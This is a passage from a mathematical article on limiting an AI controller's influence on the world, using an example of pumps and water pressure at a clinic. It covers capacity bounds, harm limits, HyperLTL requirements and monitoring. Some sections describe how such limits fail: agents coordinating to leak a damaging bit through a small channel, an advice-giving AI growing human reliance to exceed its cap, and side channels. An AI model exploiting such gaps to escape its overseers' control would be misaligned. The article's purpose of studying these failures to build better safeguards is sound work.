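Σₐ q(a) p(y|a) g(w, a) ≤ mᵧ Σₐ q(a) g(w, a) ≤ mᵧ × (expected gain before)

The first inequality replaces each p(y|a) with the maximum of its column. The second holds because no guess made before the reading has a higher expected gain than the best one. The bound applies to every guess, including the best guess for each reading, so summing over the readings shows that the expected gain after the reading is at most the expected gain before it multiplied by the sum of the column maxima.

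Replacing p(y|a) works only if no score is negative, because putting more weight on a negative score makes the sum smaller. For example, suppose the engineer can bet on a3, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or decline and score 0. If the settings are equally likely, the best choice before seeing the gauge is to decline, for an expected score of 0. After seeing the gauge, the engineer bets only when there is no water, for an expected score of 0.025, so the ratio of the second expected score to the first is infinite. Adding 1 to every score removes the negative scores and changes the ratio to 1.025/1, which is well within the bound.

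No smaller bound holds for every gain function. Alvim and colleagues show that whenever every output has some chance of occurring, some gain function has leakage equal to the Bayes capacity. This function gives larger rewards for correctly guessing rarer outputs. In the cancer example, a correct guess of "cancer" would score 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" only 1/124, which raises the leakage from zero to the full 0.87 bits.

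The observer may also care less about the output than about what led to it, such as a malicious email that the AI read before choosing a pump setting. If the email affects the pressure only through the setting, the pressure can't leak more about the email than the Bayes capacity. Mestel gives an exact formula for the most that could leak about any such hidden cause. If every value of the affected variable can occur, this maximum equals the Bayes capacity.

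### Ratios and guesses are not amounts of damage

All these limits apply to a ratio, so the absolute change they permit depends on the starting value. A factor of 1.58 could raise a one-in-a-million chance to 1.58 in a million, or a 50% chance to 79%. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a program that holds 1,000 random ten-bit passwords and reveals one of them. An attacker's chance of guessing the whole list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless, but the chance of guessing any single password rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the expected gains before and after the leak, and suggest as a rough rule that a leak matters only if the ratio and the difference are both large.

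The channel's Bayes capacity of 0.66 bits does not limit how much the controller can increase the expected harm to the clinic. a3 multiplies that harm by 5,000, while the capacity limits the increase in expected gain to a factor of 1.58. That limit doesn't apply to the harm function because a gain function scores guesses about the AI's output, and its inputs are a guess and a pump setting, not the pressure or how bad it is. If the clinic installed a tank that made a night without mains water only a nuisance, every leakage and capacity above would stay the same. A limit on harm needs a separate argument that accounts for the size of the harm.

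## Does a limit in bits limit harm, even to variables the model omits?

A limit on Bayes capacity limits harm if the limit is below 1 bit and the harm function has a maximum. The argument uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, settings a0 and a3 differ most in the probability that the clinic has no water. That never happens under a0 and happens on one night in ten under a3, so the distance between their rows is 0.10.

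### From bits to probabilities, and from probabilities to harm

Take the baseline row and one other row, and write down the larger entry in each column. This is always the baseline's entry plus any excess that the other row has over it. The baseline's entries add up to 1. The excesses add up to the distance, because the event on which the rows disagree most consists of exactly the values that the other row makes more likely. Two rows therefore obey an identity that Makur and Singh (2023), in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*, take as a starting point:

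sum of column maxima = 1 + total variation distance

For a0 and a3 the column maxima are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.10, which add up to 1.10.

Putting the controller's other settings back into the table can raise a column's maximum but can't lower it. If the whole channel has a Bayes capacity of C bits, its column maxima add up to 2^C, so for every output

distance from the baseline ≤ 2^C − 1

The next step is from probabilities to harm. The distance is the total amount of probability that moves when the output replaces the baseline. It does the most damage if all of it leaves the least harmful value and arrives at the most harmful one. So

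rise in expected harm ≤ (2^C − 1) × (greatest harm − least harm)

The last factor is the range of the harm function, which is 1,000 for the clinic. *Wiretap and Gelfand-Pinsker Channels Analogy and its Applications* (2017) gives a looser version that uses 2b instead of the range, for any function whose values lie between −b and b. Using it here would double every limit, because it allows for harms as low as −1,000.

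The column maxima of the whole pump channel add up to 1.58, so the expected harm can rise by at most 580. If the controller can choose only between a0 and a3, the limit is 100. The true rise from a0 to a3 is 99.98, slightly below the limit because a probability of 0.02 moves from low pressure, which already had a harm of 1.

Setting a2 shows how loose the limit can be. Its row is 0.48 from the baseline, which allows a rise of 480, but the true rise is only 0.48. The formula covers the case where the probability moved to "none", but here it all moved to "low". An engineer who could show that neither a0 nor a2 ever cuts off the water could use a range of 1, and the limit would then equal the true rise.

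### The same argument for Shannon capacity

If someone imposes one of two outputs, each half the time, the mutual information is the average of the relative entropies from the two rows to their midpoint. (The relative entropy from p to q, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart the two distributions are.) Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy from one to the other in nats.

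If the rows are a distance d apart, each is d/2 from the midpoint. Pinsker's inequality then makes each relative entropy at least d²/2 nats, or d²/(2 ln 2) bits. The Shannon capacity can't be smaller than that, so

distance ≤ √(2 ln 2 × Shannon capacity in bits) ≈ 1.18 × √(Shannon capacity)

The table compares the two kinds of limit for different sets of pump settings.

| Settings available | Bayes capacity | Rise it allows | Shannon capacity | Rise it allows | Largest true rise |
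|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 and a1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| a0 and a2 | 0.57 bits | 480 | 0.26 bits | 602 | 0.48 |
| a0 and a3 | 0.14 bits | 100 | 0.06 bits | 295 | 99.98 |
| All four | 0.66 bits | 580 | 0.35 bits | 695 | 99.98 |

Part of the looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* replaces it with an exact relation.

This 2014 paper gives the smallest Shannon leakage that two equally likely outputs can have at a given distance d. This minimum is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 − d)/2. For the whole pump channel, applying it lowers the allowed rise from 695 to about 665.

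Most of the gap remains, and it widens as the limit gets stricter. A limit of a hundredth of a bit allows the clinic's expected harm to rise by 7 if it is set in Bayes capacity, and by 118 if it is set in Shannon capacity. Shannon capacity can shrink with the square of the distance between rows, so it can be very small even when the rows still differ noticeably. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that no fixed multiple of the Shannon leakage always covers the Bayes capacity. A verifier who wants to limit harm should therefore set the limit in Bayes capacity.

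### Where the limit stops working

The total variation distance between two distributions is at most 1, so the formula provides no useful limit once C reaches 1 bit. A controller that can open or close the clinic's only valve has exactly 1 bit of influence, and it can raise the chance of having no water from 0 to 1. Pinsker's version stops being useful at a Shannon capacity of 0.72 bits, though the exact relation still gives a limit below 1 until the capacity reaches 1 bit.

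This is awkward for deterministic systems, whose capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable values. One reachable value gives 0 bits and two give 1 bit, so no capacity between 0 and 1 bit is possible. A rule that allowed a deterministic water network "at most half a bit" of influence would in practice allow none, and a rule that allowed 1 bit would put no limit on harm.

The formula also requires the harm function to have a maximum. Under a limit of 0.001 bits, an output can still move about 0.0007 of the probability. If the worst outcome has a harm of a billion, this can raise the expected harm by almost 700,000. If harm has no maximum, the expected harm can rise by any amount under any positive limit, however small.

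To guarantee that expected harm rises by at most r when the range is R, a verifier must limit the Bayes capacity to log₂(1 + r/R) bits. For the clinic, guaranteeing a rise of at most 1 requires a limit of 0.0014 bits. This limit would rule out a2, which has about 400 times as many bits, even though a2 raises expected harm by less than 1.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, warns that limits on leaked information often fail to limit harm when the sender is an AI agent. An ordinary program isn't designed to pick out the most damaging part of a customer's file and leak it, but two agents with enough common knowledge can agree, without communicating, on which fact would do the most damage and then send only that fact through a tiny channel. For example, a single bit may reveal whether somebody has a particular diagnosis.

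The formula above assumes that the AI uses its influence in the worst possible way, so it holds whatever the AI intends. It is also consistent with Schroeder de Witt's point that one bit can be enough to cause harm. But one of the remedies in the note is weaker than it looks. Schroeder de Witt suggests that a capacity limit can support a conclusion about harm if it is below the entropy of the most harmful fact. If half of all patients have the diagnosis, that entropy is 1 bit. A channel with a Shannon capacity of 0.9 bits meets this condition, yet it can report the diagnosis correctly almost 99% of the time.

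### Variables that nobody has modelled

So far the calculation has used the clinic's own row of probabilities, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier can do without them by using the data-processing inequality. If variable A affects variable C only through variable B, then C can't contain more bits of information about A than B contains.

Suppose that all the water on the clinic's hill comes through one junction, and that the junction is in the verifier's model. Let p(y|a) be the probability of junction pressure y when someone imposes setting a. Let z be anything further up the hill, such as the pressure at the clinic or whether a surgeon cancels an operation, and let r(z|y) be its probability when the junction pressure is y. Then

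p(z|a) = Σᵧ p(y|a) r(z|y) ≤ Σᵧ mᵧ r(z|y)

where mᵧ is the largest entry in column y of the junction's table. The right-hand side no longer depends on a, so it is also an upper limit on the largest entry in column z. For each junction pressure, the r values add up to 1 over all z. Summing both sides over z therefore gives

sum of column maxima for z ≤ sum of column maxima for the junction

The r values no longer appear, so the verifier doesn't need to know them or even what z is. In the pump example, the clinic's channel has a Bayes capacity of 0.66 bits, so the junction's channel must have a capacity of at least 0.66 bits. A verifier could therefore have found that something on the hill might be at risk without knowing the clinic existed.

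Makur and Singh show that the capacity of a two-stage chain is at most the smaller of the two stages' capacities. A large tank between the junction and the clinic could therefore also reduce the controller's influence, but the verifier would have to know about the tank to count that reduction.

The limit applies to everything on the hill together, because z can stand for the whole list of things that might be affected. It also applies to any single event. If the harm function is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its range is 1, so by the formula the event's probability rises by at most 2^C − 1. With a limit of 0.014 bits at the junction, no disaster on the hill becomes more than one percentage point more likely, even if nobody has thought of it. To turn this into a limit on expected harm, someone still has to judge how bad the worst disaster could be.

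The inequality is easiest to apply at the AI's own interface. The controller has only four settings, so it can have at most 2 bits of influence on anything in the world. This bound requires no model, but 2 bits is too many for the harm formula to give a meaningful limit.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* uses the data-processing inequality to justify its filter on a language model's actions, since nothing beyond the filter can receive more bits than the filter lets through. A filter that permits only one action still has two possible results, that action or a refusal, which makes 1 bit. This count covers only the type of action. If a permitted action is "send an email" and the model writes the text, the text carries many more bits.

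### What the argument takes for granted

The chain must have no side branches. Security researchers have known since Butler Lampson's 1973 work on confinement that programs can pass on information through means not intended for communication. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on remote logins that uses only the timing of keystrokes to make a password at least 250 times easier to search for. The pump controller could have a similar side effect through the timing of its setting or the power it draws from a supply shared with the clinic.

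A verifier can count a known side branch as part of the output. If the controller can send any of four settings in any of 60 minutes, the table needs 240 rows. The verifier can't do this for branches it doesn't know about, and a proof about the junction can't reveal them.

The table also assumes that the AI can't foresee the chance events behind its probabilities. Suppose a crew flushes one of ten pumps each night, picked at random, and the controller has an extra setting for each pump that cuts off the clinic's water when the crew is flushing that pump. Each setting cuts off the water on one night in ten. If the baseline never cuts it off, the formula allows the chance of having no water to rise by ten percentage points. But a controller that knows the crew's schedule can pick the matching setting every night, and the clinic will never have water. The verifier needs a separate table for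 each pump, as with the engineer's valve earlier. Each of those tables has a capacity of 1 bit, so the formula correctly no longer sets a limit.

People may also react to an AI's presence, whatever it outputs. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. One always held $1. The other held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned a dollar more. No AI had predicted anything, and nobody saw a prediction before choosing. Even so, 45.0% of participants took only the second box, compared with 15.3% of those told that a random generator had decided the contents.

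Participants in this experiment hadn't seen the supposed prediction, so changing it couldn't have affected their choice. Every row of the channel would be the same and the capacity would be zero, yet the AI's supposed presence clearly changed what people did. Experience didn't fully remove the effect. Among people who played five rounds with an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, 30.6% still left the dollar behind in the last round.

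*AI enhances our performance*, a 2023 study, found a similar placebo effect. Participants worked better and faster when they believed that an AI was helping them, even if the researchers had told them to expect it to make things worse. At the waterworks, staff might check gauges less often because they trust the new controller. They would do this under every setting, including a0, so the effect would not show up in any comparison with the baseline. Measuring it would require comparing the town with one that had never installed the controller.

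### The same problem in privacy

Privacy researchers have also studied leaks about variables that a model omits. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork later proved that this is impossible for a useful database, because readers may know facts that link its contents to something outside it. Researchers call the resulting leak Dalenius leakage. *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (2017) gives the example of Alan Turing's height. If a reader already knows how Turing's height compares with some average, a program that reveals the average also reveals his height, even though the program doesn't mention him.

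*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two users whose passwords are a single letter, A, B or C. Both have to update their password. The first user picks any of the three letters at random, while the second has to pick a different letter from before. For each user, an onlooker then sees one letter that is not the new password. The onlooker learns the same amount about each new password.

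But suppose that both users still use their old password on another account. The first user's new password has nothing to do with the old one, so the glimpse doesn't help anyone guess the old one. The second user's stricter rule requires the two passwords to differ, which makes the glimpsed letter the best guess for the other account. The glimpse raises the chance of guessing that account's password from a third to a half, even though the password program never touches the account.

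The data-processing inequality limits this leakage too. The glimpse multiplies the chance of guessing the second user's old password by 1.5, the largest factor that its Bayes capacity of 0.58 bits allows. Bordenabe and colleagues prove that such limits hold even for programs that change their own data, and that nobody has to know which outside variables are involved.

The mathematics is the same in both directions, but the assumptions are easier to defend for privacy. For privacy, the chain runs from the outside fact to the secret and then to what the program reveals, and an analyst can check the last link by reading the code. The glimpse also changes only what the onlooker knows, not the other account's password. For an AI's influence, the chain runs out into the world. Whether the junction is the only way for the pumps to affect the hill depends on pipes, people and power lines, so an analyst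 can't check it by reading code.

### An interface that usually ignores the AI

Designers can also keep the distance small by adding noise on purpose. Suppose a device between the controller and the pumps applies the controller's setting on 1% of nights, which it picks at random, and applies a0 on all the others. Each setting's row becomes

new row = 0.99 × baseline row + 0.01 × old row

The new row's difference from the baseline is a hundredth of the old row's. Distances were at most 1 before, so they are now at most 0.01. By the data-processing inequality, the same bound holds for everything downstream. Under a3, the increase in the clinic's expected harm drops from 99.98 to just under 1. This also works for deterministic systems, because the device supplies the randomness they lack.

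The Bayes capacity of the whole channel can be large even when the device works well. It is only 0.008 bits with the four pump settings, but an AI could have a million possible outputs, each of which would force some variable to a different value. With the same device in place, each of those values can still have a maximum probability of 0.01, and the million maxima add up to 10,000. The capacity is then log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, although no output moves any distribution by more than 0.01. The verifier can avoid this problem by comparing each output with the baseline separately, because no such pair can have a capacity above log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits.

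Any channel whose rows overlap behaves a little like this device. Adding up the smallest entry in each column gives the Doeblin coefficient. Makur and Singh explain that this is the highest probability with which a device could ignore the AI's output, draw a result from a fixed probability distribution instead, and still reproduce the same table. For the pumps it is 0.50, because the pressure is normal at least half the time under every setting, so no two rows can be more than 0.50 apart. This lowers the limit on the rise in expected harm from 580 to 500, and the limit doesn't grow just because the AI has more outputs to choose from.

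Noise reduces the benefits by the same factor as the harm, so it doesn't improve the ratio between them. If a1 saves £1,000 of electricity a night, the town with the device saves £10 a night on average. A hundred such towns would together get the same expected benefit and harm as one town that used the controller directly.

It also has to remain outside the AI's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. A person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, so a single message can shift what happens next by at most ε. But each message can also make the person more reliant on the AI. Suppose ε starts at 1%, and each message closes 5% of the remaining gap to full reliance. After twenty messages, ε is about 65%. A safety check on the first day would have found a limit of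 1%, and every later message would still pass a check against the current value of ε.

Oberman concludes that a cap on influence has to come from something the conversation can't change. A random switch wired to the pumps would qualify, at least for one output at a time. A manager's promise to follow the controller's suggestion one night in a hundred wouldn't be enough, because the controller might persuade the manager to follow it more often.

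Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice without following it, such as a driver who is told to turn left, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. The same could happen at the waterworks if staff can see the settings that the device rejects. An operator who sees the controller output a3 night after night may infer that there is a reason for it and adjust the pumps by hand. The controller would then influence the pumps on the other 99 nights too.

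## How is a limit on influence written as a requirement on trajectories?

A channel describes one choice and one result, but the verifier's world model describes a town over many nights. To prove that the controller stays within a limit on influence, the verifier has to state that limit as a formal requirement on the model's trajectories. A trajectory, which verification papers call a trace, is one complete run of a system over time. The controller's existing specification is also a requirement on trajectories, and each trajectory either keeps the reservoir and the mains within their limits or doesn't. A limit on influence needs a different form because it can't be checked on a single trajectory.

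### Why one trajectory is not enough

Suppose Tuesday's log shows low pressure at the clinic. Whether the controller caused it depends on what the pressure would have been in a different trajectory, where the controller had another setting. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes the same point about noninterference. Under noninterference, a run is acceptable only if the system also has a run without the secret users' commands that looks the same to everyone else. A limit on average response time has the same structure, since a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

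Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement a hyperproperty if it allows or forbids whole systems, treating each system as the set of all its trajectories. An ordinary requirement applies to each trajectory separately, and a system passes if all its trajectories are allowed.

When engineers fill in the details of a design, they remove some of the system's possible behaviours. This can't break an ordinary requirement, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a design that allows a program to print 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both values are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If an engineer makes the program always print the secret, the program has fewer possible behaviours, but its output now reveals the secret.

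### Noninterference in HyperLTL

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, a formal language for such requirements. It extends linear temporal logic, which describes a single trajectory using operators such as □, meaning "at every moment". HyperLTL adds names for trajectories, together with ∀π ("for every trajectory π") and ∃π ("for some trajectory π"), so that a formula can compare several trajectories. Noninterference for a deterministic system can then be written as

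∀π. ∀π′. □(π =_I π′) → □(π =_O π′)

The expression π =_I π′ means that the two trajectories agree on every variable in the list I. In security, I contains the public inputs and O the public outputs. The secret is in neither list, so it can differ between the two trajectories. The formula means that any two trajectories with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are.

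To limit an AI's impact, one can put the environment's inputs, such as the rainfall and the position of the clinic's valve, in the list I and the protected variables in the list O. The AI's output is in neither list. The formula then means that, for given rainfall and valve position, the protected variables follow the same course whatever the AI does.

This works only if the AI in the model can give any of its outputs in any environment. Suppose the model instead contains the actual controller, a deterministic program that chooses its setting from the rainfall. Two trajectories with the same rainfall then have the same setting and the same pressures, so the formula holds even if the controller cuts off the clinic every time it rains. As with the channel, the verifier has to set the outputs itself rather than only observe the ones the controller chooses.

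The list I should also contain only things the AI can't affect. Suppose it includes how much water residents use, and residents use less when the pressure falls. A night when the controller lowers the pressure then differs from a normal night in I as well as O, so the formula places no requirement on that pair. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a formula for independence that partly solves this. Applied here, it would require the protected variables to agree up to and including the first moment when the environment's inputs differ. The pressure falls before residents react, so this version detects the change. It would still miss a controller that first persuades residents to use more water and changes the pressure only through them.

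### Counting the possible futures

Noninterference is too strict for a controller that has to run pumps. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, study requirements that limit how many trajectories may stand in a given relation. They write a limit of c bits as

∀π. #σ:O. □(π =_I σ) ≤ 2^c

| Part of the formula | Meaning | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
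| ∀π | Take any trajectory π as a reference | Any run of the town's water system |
| #σ:O | Count the trajectories σ, treating those with the same O throughout as one | Count the different courses that the protected pressures can take |
| □(π =_I σ) | Include only those that agree with π on I at every moment | The rainfall and valve position are the same as in the reference run |
| ≤ 2^c | The count must be at most 2^c | For 1 bit, at most two different courses |

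When c is 0, only one course is possible and the formula reduces to noninterference. Plain HyperLTL can express the same limits by stating that no 2^c + 1 trajectories have the same I but each a different O. But a 10-bit limit would then need 1,025 trajectory variables, while the counting formula always needs two.

In a deterministic system, the logarithm of this count is the Bayes capacity. The count covers entire trajectories, so if the controller can choose between two pressures at the clinic every night, a 30-night run has 2³⁰ possible courses, or 30 bits of influence. A run that never ends has infinitely many, so it would exceed any fixed limit. A verifier can treat each night as a separate trajectory, or let the limit grow with the length of the run. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (Sahai, Subramanyan and Sinha, 2020) allows the second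 option, because its limit can be a formula containing the system's parameters, such as the number of nights.

Timing can also inflate the count. HyperLTL compares trajectories moment by moment, so if a controller's only influence is to shift a harmless dip in pressure by a few minutes, each starting time counts as a different trajectory. Finkbeiner describes extensions that allow trajectories to run at different speeds.

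The count also applies to variables that the model omits. If the pressure at the junction below the clinic can take at most 2^c courses, the same limit holds for everything on the hill that depends only on that pressure and on the inputs in I. This is the counting version of the data-processing inequality. It again requires the junction to be the only route from the pumps to the hill.

### Adding a baseline

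The counting formula treats all possible futures alike, and none of them represents the AI doing nothing. Clarkson and colleagues describe a requirement called noninference that can supply this baseline. In security, it means that replacing every secret input with a dummy value leaves what the public sees unchanged. With the AI's null output as the dummy, it becomes

∀π. ∃π′. □ null(π′) ∧ □(π =_I π′) ∧ □(π =_O π′)

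For every trajectory, there must be another with the same environment inputs and protected variables in which the AI gives only the null output.

If chance also affects the protected variables, this formula tests only whether an outcome is possible under the baseline, not how likely it is. For the pressure at the clinic on a single night, setting a2 passes because both normal and low pressure can occur under a0, even though a2 makes low pressure 25 times as likely. Setting a3 fails because the clinic never loses its water under a0. But if a0 had even a one-in-a-billion chance of cutting off the water, a3 would pass too.

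Replacing ∃ with ∀ makes the requirement stricter, since every baseline trajectory with the same environment then has to match. Even a0 would fail this version unless I includes the chance events, because the pressure under a0 is normal on some nights and low on others.

Both versions use a world in which the AI never acted as the baseline. To use a world in which it stops acting tonight instead, the verifier would require π′ to match π until tonight and contain only null outputs afterwards. The formula makes the choice of baseline explicit, but it doesn't remove the faults that Naiff and Goel found in each candidate baseline.

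### What tests can show

An engineer can prove that a controller breaks some limits by simulating a few runs, but for other limits no number of runs is enough. Clarkson and Schneider's distinction between safety and liveness hyperproperties explains why. If a system violates a safety hyperproperty, some finite set of finite runs proves it, whatever further runs show. No such set can refute a liveness hyperproperty, because some system that satisfies the hyperproperty could always have produced the same runs.

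*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) applies this distinction to limits on leakage in deterministic programs with equally likely inputs. An upper limit on min-entropy leakage is a safety hyperproperty. The leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs, so 2^c + 1 runs with different outputs prove that it exceeds c bits. In a deterministic version of the water network, three runs that give normal pressure, low pressure and no water would show that the leakage exceeds 1 bit.

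An upper limit on Shannon leakage is a liveness hyperproperty, so no finite set of runs can prove that a controller breaks it. The same three runs could come from a controller with a million other outputs that all leave the pressure normal. If every output is equally likely, that controller's Shannon leakage is less than 0.0001 bits. However many runs are added, a controller with still more harmless outputs could have produced them. Runs can't prove that the limit holds either, because any untried output might lead to a new result.

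Yasuoka and Terauchi's result assumes no upper limit on the number of possible inputs. With only four pump settings, an engineer could try them all and calculate either kind of leakage exactly. Trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and an AI that writes text has far too many possible outputs to try.

The difficulty comes from averaging over equally likely inputs, not from Shannon's formula. For a deterministic program, the Shannon capacity depends only on the number of outputs, so Yasuoka and Terauchi also classify a limit on it as a safety hyperproperty. This is another reason to limit capacities, which harmless outputs can't lower.

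The baseline requirement with ∃ is also a liveness hyperproperty, because a matching run with the null output may exist even if a tester hasn't found one. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that formulas with only ∀ are enough for safety hyperproperties such as noninterference, while liveness hyperproperties generally need both ∀ and ∃.

Another advantage of safety hyperproperties is that they still hold when engineers narrow a design. Removing trajectories cannot increase the count in the counting formula, but it can break the baseline requirement. If the pressure is never low under a0 in a more detailed model, a2 no longer has a matching baseline run and fails the requirement.

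### Monitoring a running system

Clarkson and Schneider's tester can reset the system at any time and start a new run. This is easy in a simulator, but nobody can rerun a past day in the real town with a different pump setting.

Finkbeiner describes two ways to monitor hyperproperties. A parallel monitor watches a fixed number of runs side by side. For the pumps, this could mean running several copies of a simulator with tonight's rainfall and a different setting in each, though the results would be only as good as the simulator. A sequential monitor receives runs one at a time and compares each with the earlier ones, so it can work from the town's own logs.

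Under a limit of c bits, the sequential monitor can report a violation only after it finds 2^c + 1 nights with the same environmental inputs but all with different trajectories of the protected variables. If the inputs include detailed weather and demand, no two nights may ever match, and the monitor will report nothing however much influence the controller has. Grouping similar nights would give it more to compare, but differences in the weather could then look like the controller's influence.

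Chance creates a similar problem, because in a noisy system the pressures on two otherwise identical nights may differ for reasons unrelated to the controller. A finite number of runs then provides only statistical evidence that the controller has exceeded a limit on Bayes capacity, not proof.

### Counts and distances

Counting trajectories has the same weakness that Lacombe and Bardin found in counting values. A limit of 1 bit permits two futures, and those two could be "unchanged" and "destroyed".

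The alternative is to limit how far a protected quantity y can move from its baseline:

∀π. ∀π′. □(null(π′) ∧ π =_I π′) → □(|y(π) − y(π′)| ≤ d)

A limit on influence resembles what engineers call robustness, which Finkbeiner describes as a guarantee that a system won't stray far from its expected trajectory when something disturbs it. Here, the AI is the disturbance. HyperLTL's basic statements are only true or false, but extensions can handle real-valued quantities such as pressure.

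If y is the harm itself, this formula limits the increase in harm directly, without using bits, but someone must supply a harm function that covers everything that matters. If y is a physical quantity, d needs a unit, and the same change can be trivial in one case and serious in another. For example, a pressure of 1 bar supports a column of water about 10 metres high. If the clinic is 30 metres above the junction, a fall from 3.1 to 2.8 bar at the junction cuts off its water, while a fall from 6 to 5.7 bar leaves it well supplied.

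A limit of half a bar at the junction would permit both changes, so a distance requirement doesn't carry over to omitted variables the way a count does. To extend the requirement up the hill, the verifier would have to know what is there and how strongly all of it responds to pressure.

Another kind of distance is the number of moments at which two trajectories differ. Finkbeiner uses HyperLTL to require any two messages produced by an error-resistant code to differ in at least d places. A verifier could instead set a maximum, requiring the clinic's pressure to differ from its baseline on at most three nights per run. This requires no unit of pressure, but it would count a night without water the same as a night of slightly low pressure.

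Sahai and colleagues let the user define when two futures are "different", but they require "not different" to be an equivalence relation, so if A is not different from B, and B is not different from C, then A must not be different from C. Counting two futures as different only if they are more than some distance apart would combine the approaches, but it can break this rule. With a threshold of half a bar, pressures of 2.0 and 2.4 bar would count as the same, as would 2.4 and 2.8, but 2.0 and 2.8 would count as different. Fixed bands, such as below 2 bar, from 2 to 3 and above 3, satisfy the rule, but someone who knows which differences matter would have to set the boundaries.

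### Requirements with probabilities

The counting formula was designed for deterministic systems, and when chance is involved, its result depends on how the model is set up. Suppose a number from 1 to 100, drawn at random each night, represents everything about the night that nobody controls. Setting a0 gives low pressure on numbers 1 and 2, a2 gives low pressure on 1 to 50, and a3 cuts off the water on 91 to 100. These choices reproduce the probabilities in the pump table. If the number is in I, the controller can produce at most two different pressures on any given number, so its influence is 1 bit.

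Now suppose a3 cuts off the water on numbers 1 to 10 instead. The probabilities are the same, but on number 5 the pressure is normal under a0, low under a2 and absent under a3. The count is now three possible pressures, or 1.58 bits. The Bayes capacity is 0.66 bits in both cases. The count is higher because it covers a controller that knows the number before choosing a setting. If the number is left out of I, a controller stuck on a0 again appears to have 1 bit of influence.

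Sahai and colleagues show that a count can represent a probability if the system draws each trajectory from a finite set of equally likely ones. Their example is a game in which Peggy tries to convince Victor, who is colour-blind, that two hats have different colours. In each round, Victor secretly swaps the hats or leaves them alone, then asks Peggy whether he swapped them. If the hats are the same colour, she can only guess. For every run in which she guesses correctly in all R rounds, there are 2^R − 1 other runs with the same swaps in which she makes a mistake. Her chance of fooling Victor is therefore at most 1 in 2^R, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

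The same method works for the numbered nights. For each setting, the verifier counts the numbers that leave the clinic without water and allows at most one, which limits the probability of that outcome to 1%. Setting a3 fails because it has ten such numbers. The method requires dividing chance into equally likely cases, as with coin tosses, which is rarely possible for events like burst pipes.

Other logics handle probabilities directly, which Clarkson and colleagues left to future work in 2014. Finkbeiner lists three: HyperPCTL, HyperPCTL* and PHL. PHL describes systems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses an action at each step and chance determines the next state. It extends HyperLTL with probabilities and quantifiers over strategies, which are rules for choosing actions. Recent papers in this area include *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability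 (Extended Version)* (2025), *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) and *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026).

With strategies and probabilities available, a verifier can compare the AI with its baseline by requiring that, for every strategy s,

P_s(no water) ≤ P_null(no water) + 0.01

Setting a3 fails because it raises this probability from 0 to 0.10, while a2 passes because it never cuts off the water. The requirement covers only one event, but applying it to every event limits the total variation distance from the baseline to 0.01. The clinic's pressure has three possible values, so six comparisons are enough, one for each value and one for each pair.

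A limit of C bits on the Bayes capacity compares several strategies at once. For all strategies s₁, s₂ and s₃,

P_s₁(normal) + P_s₂(low) + P_s₃(none) ≤ 2^C

The largest possible value of the left side is the sum of the column maxima, so the pump controller meets a limit of 0.66 bits but not one of 0.65.

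## How are the bounds computed, and for how large a system?

Anyone with the pump table can find its Bayes capacity by adding three numbers. But a verifier often has only the code of a world model that could generate such a table, or a simulator it can run but not inspect. When the verifier knows less about the system, the calculation takes more computation and gives a weaker result.

### With a complete table

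Bayes capacity depends only on the column maxima, and it can still be bounded when the table's entries are uncertain. If each probability in the pump table could be up to 0.01 too low, the maxima add up to at most 1.61 instead of 1.58, and the capacity is at most 0.69 bits instead of 0.66.

Shannon capacity requires a search for the worst q, the probabilities with which someone imposes each output. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard method in 1972. It starts with any q that gives every output some weight, then repeats three steps:

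1. Average the rows, weighted by q, to get p*(y).
2. Give each output a score D(a) = Σᵧ p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a)/p*(y)], the relative entropy from its row to the average.
3. Multiply each q(a) by 2^D(a), then rescale so that the new values add up to 1.

An output scores highly if its row differs a lot from the average row, so the third step moves weight towards outputs that are easy to recognise from their effects.

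If all four pump settings start at 25%, the average row is 0.84, 0.135 and 0.025. The scores D(a) are 0.16 bits for a0 and a1, 0.57 for a2 and 0.29 for a3. Multiplying each setting's 25% by 2^D(a) and rescaling raises a2 to 30.0% and lowers the other three.

Each round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the capacity. The average score, weighted by q, is a lower bound because it is the Shannon leakage for the current q. The highest score is an upper bound.

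| Round | a0 and a1, each | a2 | a3 | Capacity is at least | Capacity is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
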